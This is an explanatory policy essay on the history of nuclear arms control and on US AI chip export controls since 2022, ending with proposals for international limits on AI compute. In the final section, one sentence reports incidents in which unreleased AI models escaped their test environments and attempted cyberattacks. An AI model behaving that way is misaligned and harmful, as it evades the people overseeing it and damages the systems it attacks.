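Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported by telegram that it would ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed. The Soviet Union wanted this done before international controls were set up, which was nearly the reverse of the order the United States wanted.

| Order | American plan | Soviet proposal |
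|---|---|---|
| First | Create the Authority and bring the world's uranium under its control | Ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| Next | Transfer dangerous plants to the Authority and put punishments in place | Destroy existing weapons within three months |
| Last | Stop making American bombs and dispose of the existing ones | Work out a system of controls |

The American and Soviet governments each asked the other to take the step that would be hardest to reverse. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign geologists and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

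The consultants, Barnard and colleagues, wanted the United States to remain relatively secure if the plan broke down, and pointed out that the existing plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition. Acheson's committee added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs by any particular date. These precautions were sensible for the United States but gave the Soviet Union little reason to act first.

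Baruch's stand on the veto made agreement even harder, because the Soviet Union was usually outvoted in the United Nations and its Security Council veto was its main protection there. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

The Soviet government later offered to start the ban and the controls at the same time, according to a 1949 parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. That offer did not lead to an agreement either, so the order of steps was probably not the only obstacle. The majority's plan still denied every government a veto over the control agency's work, and the Soviet Union did not want a foreign body to own its nuclear plants. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International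 Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Soviet scientists tested one four years later.

### The Atomic Energy Act

While these talks were going on, Congress made nuclear technology a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material in the United States and nearly all the plants that made it. Many scientists had campaigned for civilian control because an earlier bill would have given military officers more influence, and the Act limited the army's control over the technology.

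The Act also restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, unless the commission decided to release them. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because the restriction applies from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Anyone who disclosed it in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

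The government tested this power in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to print an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had relied on unclassified publications and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court decided whether the rule violated the constitutional right to free speech.

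Britain was among the first countries hurt by the new law, which ended most of its nuclear cooperation with the United States. British scientists had helped build the bomb, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 that the two countries would keep working together after the war. Most members of Congress did not know about this secret agreement when they passed the law. In January 1947 British ministers decided to build their own bomb, which they tested in 1952. Congress allowed close cooperation again in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

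The law delayed an ally without stopping it, and came too late to keep the most important secrets from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Oppenheimer's laboratory, had passed details of the bomb's design to Soviet agents in 1945.

Congress loosened the state monopoly by letting companies own reactors in 1954 and fissile material in 1964. But until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and it also made the country's bombs. The aviation regulator that Carlsmith describes, by contrast, approves aircraft but doesn't build them.

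### The bargain of 1968

By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and they led the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so.

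All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The bargain is very unequal, because inspectors can look for forbidden material, while the promise to negotiate has no deadline.

Many governments still had good reasons to accept. They did not want to pay for a bomb but feared that a neighbour might build one, and the United States had promised to protect some of them. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the treaty has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

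Members extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, so those without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it expire. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made agreements outside the treaty. The last of these limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026.

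### What inspectors and suppliers can stop

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. A country declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves material between visits. They pay particular attention to amounts that could be enough for a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

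Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* puts Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it is at 60%, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at 25 kilograms each. This agrees with the estimate by Rafael Grossi, the UN nuclear agency's director, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs if it decided to and enriched the uranium further.

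Accounting works less well against a country that declares only part of what it has. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take samples at undeclared places, but countries do not have to sign it.

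The IAEA also cannot punish anyone. Its board can refer a violation to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised weapon states has a veto, the arrangement Baruch had warned against.

The record since then has been better than the consultants of 1946 would have expected. They thought inspection could not provide security if countries kept their own plants, yet Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have enriched uranium for years without building bombs. But those countries may not have wanted bombs, and the consultants' doubts look more justified in Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

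Supplier countries also try to limit the spread of nuclear weapons through export controls. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on what members should sell and under what conditions. Like CoCom, it works by consensus and has no inspectors or courts.

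Smugglers found ways around these controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took designs for uranium enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s, used them for Pakistan's bomb, and later sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008, under American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to the controls so that its members could sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which had tested nuclear weapons and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

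### How far the weapons spread

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them now: the five recognised nuclear states plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The treaty does not fully explain this. Kennedy was describing what could happen, and forecasters at the time tended to list countries that could build a bomb, without knowing how many wanted one. The United States also pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop their weapons programs, and its protection gave several allies less need for their own weapons. Countries determined to build bombs could stay out of the treaty, so members would look more restrained than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

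The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this last problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They modelled which countries were likely to join the treaty and still found that members were substantially less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This makes it more plausible that the treaty helped, though a model can adjust only for motives that show up in the data.

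South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them up. It had six bombs and parts of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. IAEA inspectors could check his account because the government opened its sites and records. De Klerk gave the order as the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and his white minority government wanted to end its isolation. Some historians think it also wanted to keep the bombs from the majority government that would soon replace it. The treaty gave South Africa a recognised way to prove that it had disarmed, but security and politics seem to explain the decision better.

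North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and froze its plutonium production in 1994 under a deal with the United States. After that deal collapsed, it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and it tested a bomb in 2006. It had obtained know-how and materials while it was a member, and the other members had no agreed way to make it give them back.

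### The costs of enforcing the rules by force

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq. Their main public argument was that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons of mass destruction, including a revived nuclear programme. The IAEA's inspectors had returned to Iraq four months earlier. Less than two weeks before the invasion, the agency's director told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of such a programme. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

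The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, put American spending on the Iraq war at about $815 billion by 2014. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers died. Iraq Body Count, which tallies reported deaths, has documented more than 180,000 civilian deaths from violence since the invasion, including those in the later war against the Islamic State group. The suspicion that Iraq had a forbidden programme helped the Bush administration win support for the war, even though inspectors in Iraq had correctly reported finding no evidence of one. But the control of nuclear weapons can't fairly be blamed for all of the deaths and spending, since the administration had other reasons for wanting Saddam Hussein gone and the Security Council never authorised the invasion.

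Military attacks can also encourage a state to seek nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no organised nuclear weapons programme before the attack and secretly started one afterwards.

Iran may now be a similar case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again in February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The strikes ruined much of the programme, but they also left outsiders knowing less about what remains. Naharnet reported in November 2026 that inspectors had still not been allowed into the sites bombed in 2025 and had been unable to check the enriched uranium since then, although their guidelines call for monthly checks.

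### The treaty in 2026

Iran is openly considering whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The IAEA's board voted in September to refer Iran to the Security Council. On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, asked the authorities to review the country's membership, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that members of parliament also debated a change in nuclear doctrine. By 23 November several bills on withdrawal were ready and awaiting a decision, an Iranian lawmaker told the Russian agency RIA Novosti.

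The treaty's members meet every five years to review it. Their conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate dispute was over a line declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the result "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

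Observers disagree about how much the U.S.-Iran dispute explains the 11th NPT Review Conference's failure to reach consensus. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue, and thinks such meetings should not focus on regional disputes. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for refusing meaningful new steps towards disarmament, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) makes a similar criticism.

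The drafts support this criticism. According to the United Nations account, negotiators removed or weakened several passages, including criticism of growing arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Even an agreed document would therefore have committed the five nuclear-weapon states to little. The treaty's obligations remain in force without an agreed document, and the next conference is due in 2031.

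### Presidents and the bomb

Nuclear weapons also changed who held power inside the countries that had them. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. This took the decision away from military officers, who had been preparing to use more bombs as they became available.

No American law requires the president to get anyone's agreement before ordering a nuclear attack. The president would normally consult advisers, but only has to prove his or her identity with a code and choose a plan. Crews could then launch land-based missiles within minutes. Officers can refuse an order they consider illegal, though they would have very little time to decide. During the Cold War, presidents secretly allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach the president.

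The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the bomb transformed the presidency. The wartime project to build it cost about $2 billion, and only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. Wills thinks this secret, unaccountable project became a model for the government that followed, with its classified programmes, intelligence agencies and permanent state of emergency. Because the president might have to start a nuclear war at any moment, Americans got used to treating him as a commander they should not question.

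Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, makes a more radical argument in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which it last used in 1942, and a conventional war requires many thousands of soldiers, who can resist or refuse. Scarry sees both as requiring leaders to obtain consent before they kill on a large scale. A president with nuclear weapons needs neither a vote nor an army, and could kill millions with the help of a few crews. She concludes that these weapons are incompatible with constitutional government, however carefully a president handles them.

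Scarry's argument is convincing about nuclear war, but the bomb is a weaker explanation for why Congress lost control over other wars. Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without a declaration of war, and he needed a large conventional army to fight there. Presidents had also expanded their powers in earlier emergencies, notably Lincoln in the Civil War and Wilson in the First World War. During the Cold War, the United States acquired a large permanent army and alliances around the world, and either could have strengthened the presidency without nuclear weapons.

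Congress and the courts also kept more power than Wills's account might suggest. A joint congressional committee closely supervised the Atomic Energy Commission for three decades, and in 1974 the threat of impeachment forced Richard Nixon to resign even though he had sole authority to use thousands of warheads. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith argues that courts, journalists and government lawyers came to watch the presidency more closely than before. But none of them could reliably stop a launch order in the few minutes available.

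### Power from the weapon and power from the restriction

The authority to launch nuclear weapons comes from having them. The French president gained this authority in 1964, while France was building up its nuclear force, and kept it while France stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even if every country were free to build nuclear weapons, each country that built them would still have to decide who could launch them.

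The UN Charter gave Security Council vetoes to the main powers on the winning side of the Second World War. Governments signed it in June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, so the veto did not come from nuclear weapons or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government in Taiwan, which had no nuclear weapons, held China's seat on the council until 1971, even though Communist China had tested a bomb in 1964. The veto does, however, protect the five permanent members from the council's power to enforce the treaty.

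The Non-Proliferation Treaty adds to the power of the states it allows to have nuclear weapons, mainly by reducing the number of opponents who could deter them. The United States invaded Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, but has not invaded North Korea, which has them. This comparison is suggestive at best, since North Korea could already destroy much of Seoul with conventional artillery and has China as a neighbour. The treaty also benefits smaller states by making their neighbours less likely to have nuclear weapons.

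Inside the United States, it is harder to separate ordinary military secrecy from the effort to keep others from learning how to build the bomb. Any army wants to hide the design of its best weapons. But the government's power to silence private citizens who work out a design for themselves came from the effort to keep that knowledge from others. That power has outlasted the American monopoly by more than seventy years. Nine countries now have the bomb, and American law still treats information about nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it is created.

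## Licensing AI chips: United States export controls since 2022

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. These export controls are by far the largest existing regime that limits AI compute. Like CoCom, they deny a technology to a rival while leaving domestic companies free to use it, so American developers can buy as many chips as they can afford.

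The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences. When it relaxed one rule in January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said the change would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). The aim is national advantage, and officials can loosen the controls whenever they think selling more chips would serve it better. A limit on everyone would have to restrict American companies too, so the chip controls are better evidence about licensing and smuggling than about how such a limit would work.

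### From the first rules to the revenue share

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send China chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. The rule covered Nvidia's H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections and could legally be sold to China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed criterion and judged chips mainly by processing speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a much slower processor but fast memory, and was well suited to running trained models. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor.

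In its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend licensing to the whole world. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, about 18 close allies would have faced few limits. Most other countries would have had a quota of roughly 50,000 H100s each until 2027, unless they got special permission. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts of it still applied.

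Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25%. BIS put this into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule required officials to consider each application on its merits instead of refusing by default.

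The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule at the same time.

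### How officials decide on a licence

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The H200 has the same processing speed and better memory. BIS will consider a sale to China only if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The November rule applies to data centres above 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

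The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the promises an exporter must make to sell H200s to China. The sale must not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that American customers need for similar or better chips. The buyer must screen its customers and keep military users out. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch. Total sales of a chip to China cannot exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send China up to 300,000.

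An exporter who meets all these conditions still has no right to a licence. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. If the agencies disagree, the case can go up through committees of increasingly senior officials to the president, much as disputed cases could in the Cold War.

The administration can also change the rules quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS issue rules without first asking for public comment, as BIS did both times in 2026. The act also exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary court review. Congress could change the law, but it would usually need either the president's agreement or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

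BIS does not always make the decision itself. Its announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. If that is correct, the staff who checked the long list of conditions did not entirely control the outcome.

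### The revenue share as a licence rent

The 15% arrangement of August 2025 produced very little revenue. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the following quarter, so the US government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

The 25% arrangement involved much larger sums. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, which ended in October 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A 25% share of those sales is $600 million.

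The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law forbids charging a fee for a licence application, so the government collects its share through a 25% tariff that Trump imposed on importing these chips into the United States. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan but must pass through an American laboratory before going to China, so they would presumably incur the tariff on the way, as the law firm Covington explains in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The treasury may have received less than $600 million, since the tariff depends on a chip's declared value at import, which can be lower than its final price.

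The licence rent here is the $2.4 billion minus the cost of supplying the chips. That cost is hard to estimate because Nvidia makes large profits everywhere and might have sold the same chips to other customers, or used the same factory capacity to supply them. If those other sales would have earned it $1.5 billion, the licences would be worth $900 million, of which the government would get $600 million and Nvidia $300 million. If they would have earned it $1.8 billion, the government would get the whole rent. Nvidia chose to sell to China, so it presumably expected to earn less than $1.8 billion elsewhere. If it paid the full 25%, the licences were probably worth at least $600 million in a single quarter.

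In Krueger's examples from India and Turkey, officials could take part of the rent as bribes. With the chip licences, the money goes openly to the treasury, which is better. But the government now earns money by approving sales that it had restricted on national security grounds. The sum is tiny compared with a federal budget of about $7 trillion, so it is unlikely to decide many cases. The precedent may matter more, because a future president could demand money or other concessions from any company that needs a licence.

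### Who gained power

Presidents could restrict exports long before the AI boom, but that authority now covers a much more valuable product. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in one quarter. Within a year, Trump used his discretion to block exports of one chip and then allow them, set a price for exporting another, and drop his predecessor's worldwide system of controls.

American officials also gained authority over companies abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over chips made in other countries with American technology. The November rule goes further and covers changes in what a data centre does with chips it already has. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia may need Washington's permission to take on a large Chinese customer, even if it bought its chips from someone else years earlier. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made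 contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind had been legal.

Nvidia gained unusual access to the officials making these decisions but also became more dependent on them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped persuade Trump to allow the sales. When Huang was briefly absent from the job in November 2026, Trump called him twice. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Boards normally choose a chief executive on their own, but a board whose company needs export licences has good reason to consider the administration's views.

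Allied governments have some bargaining power because their companies supply essential equipment. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China since 2019. In 2023, after American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan began requiring licences for more kinds of chipmaking equipment. The United States would have found it much harder to hold back Chinese chipmaking without Dutch and Japanese cooperation. But allied governments have mostly followed American policy, and they do not appear to have gained much from their position beyond helping to stop the diffusion rule.

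The American and Chinese governments have both helped give Chinese chipmakers a home market with much less foreign competition. Covington reports that in January 2026, just as Washington opened the way for exports of Nvidia's H200, Beijing told several companies that it would approve imports only in special cases, such as university research. Chinese chip buyers bear the cost of this protection. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's best new chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip offers about 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar, although the two offer about the same memory speed per dollar.

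### What the controls cost Nvidia

Nvidia's losses are clearest for the H20. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell, and reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth. That August, Huang told investors that the Chinese market could have been worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company had been free to sell competitive products. He was arguing for looser controls, so his estimate is probably high.

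The loss also depends on whether Nvidia could sell its chips to someone else. *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the company's total revenue rose 103% in a year. Its $130 billion forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from China. If customers elsewhere want every chip Nvidia can make, losing China costs it relatively little. It would lose much more if demand weakened, or if Chinese chipmakers used their protected market to become serious competitors abroad.

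The $2.4 billion of licensed sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In November 2026 the company stopped shipping these chips to China, although the government still allowed it. Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, spoke of national security changing the company's market.

### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

Estimates of how many chips reach China illegally are very rough. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle figure. That would be enough to fill one of China's largest AI data centres.

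The most prominent case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. The $12 billion is the value of the deals, so it does not indicate how many chips were diverted.

Huang testified about this before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He acknowledged for the first time that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and was improving its safeguards. Senators also questioned him about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

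The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, focused more on the government's role, asking why it had let Huang increase his profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She also accused him of lying to the public to justify his sales to China. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight".

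The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December, so Congress was trying to hold the controls' enforcer to account. But nobody at the hearing established how many chips had reached China. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) treats this as one of the main open questions.

The controls have expanded partly because Chinese developers found ways around them. Developers who could not buy the best chips rented them in countries such as Malaysia, and the US government responded by regulating foreign data centres and their customers. Each such rule requires companies to collect more information about who is using their machines. Officials may well have had good reasons for every step, but they now have far more authority than they claimed in 2022.

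### How far behind China is

The best-documented comparison covers one site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite photographs to identify the cooling equipment on its buildings. From this they worked out how much heat the equipment could remove, and so how much power the servers inside could use. They found four buildings suited to AI, three of them already running. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips would have been available when each building opened.

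They concluded that Horinger was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these could do the work of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, or about eight times as much if Horinger is at the top of that range.

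One site cannot represent a country, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres may be slightly larger. Epoch AI's estimates of total chip production also show a very wide gap.

| | Computing power, in H100s |
|---|---|
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million |
| All chips Huawei makes in 2026 | 880,000 |
| All chips Nvidia makes in 2026 | 23 million |

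These figures compare the chips' theoretical performance. The difference in practice is probably larger because Huawei's software is less mature. But Huawei is good at connecting hundreds of weaker chips into one fast system, and it is not China's only chipmaker.

Chinese developers already use domestic chips for serious work. DeepSeek has adapted its models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Running a finished model on weaker chips is usually easier than training a new one on them, but the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible. It also examines remarks about Huawei's systems in a leaked transcript from DeepSeek's founder.

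### Whether the controls hold China back or help it become independent

Changes in Huawei's chips are better evidence that the controls work than its gap with Nvidia, which would probably exist anyway. According to Epoch AI, many of the processors in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, and Huawei now has to rely much more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with older equipment. Huawei shrank each processor from about 665 square millimetres to 400, probably because larger ones are more likely to contain defects and SMIC would have wasted too many. It was also short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the most widely produced version of its new chip moves data at half the speed of the 910C. Huawei is unlikely to have accepted these compromises if it could have freely bought what it needed.

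*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The comparison shows how much the controls withhold, but sales on that scale were never likely under the January rule, because Nvidia would first have had to supply six million H200s to American customers. China spent $2.4 billion in one quarter, which bought around 80,000 chips if they cost about $30,000 each. Together those chips have roughly the computing power of Horinger.

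Critics argue that restricted chips still reach China and that the controls push it to build its own chip industry. Huawei's output is rising from 800,000 chips in 2025 to an estimated 1.5 million in 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that another Chinese company, Iluvatar CoreX, has published tests in which its chip beats the H200 on selected measures. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028.

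However, some of this apparent self-sufficiency comes from leakage. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and expects the stockpile to run out that year. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

It is also unclear how much the controls caused China's push to make its own chips. Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the first controls. When Washington allowed sales of the H200 to China, Beijing restricted the chip, and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks complained that China was rejecting it (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Selling China better chips might therefore not make it stop developing its own, although the controls have probably made Chinese companies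 more willing to use domestic chips.

Both readings can be right over different periods. The controls appear to be depriving China of a great deal of computing power now, and they may also leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Someone who expects the most important advances in AI within a few years will care mainly about the first effect. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia before 2030, partly because Nvidia keeps improving too.

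## Who would decide and inspect under proposed limits on AI compute

Unlike the chip export controls, a limit meant to slow AI development would have to bind American companies too, so somebody would need the authority to set it, check compliance and punish anyone who broke it.

Calls for such a limit increased in 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Lifland and colleagues, the signers wanted the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, connects their calls with incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. The Atlantic Council's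 *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) refers to new commitments from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

The employees asked for tools but did not specify who would use them. A company that makes a commitment also judges whether it is keeping it, unless it lets an outsider check. More detailed proposals would assign the checking to foreign inspectors, private auditors or the US government.

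### A council of two

The most detailed proposal is a 15-article draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to postpone superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task) for decades if necessary. Their limits depend on how much computation a training run uses.

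| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Ban |

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the thresholds. The council could act only if all its members agreed, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

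Other countries would have much less say. They could suggest amendments, but amendments would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed on them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would not have to sign. Scher and colleagues would encourage it to declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear material.

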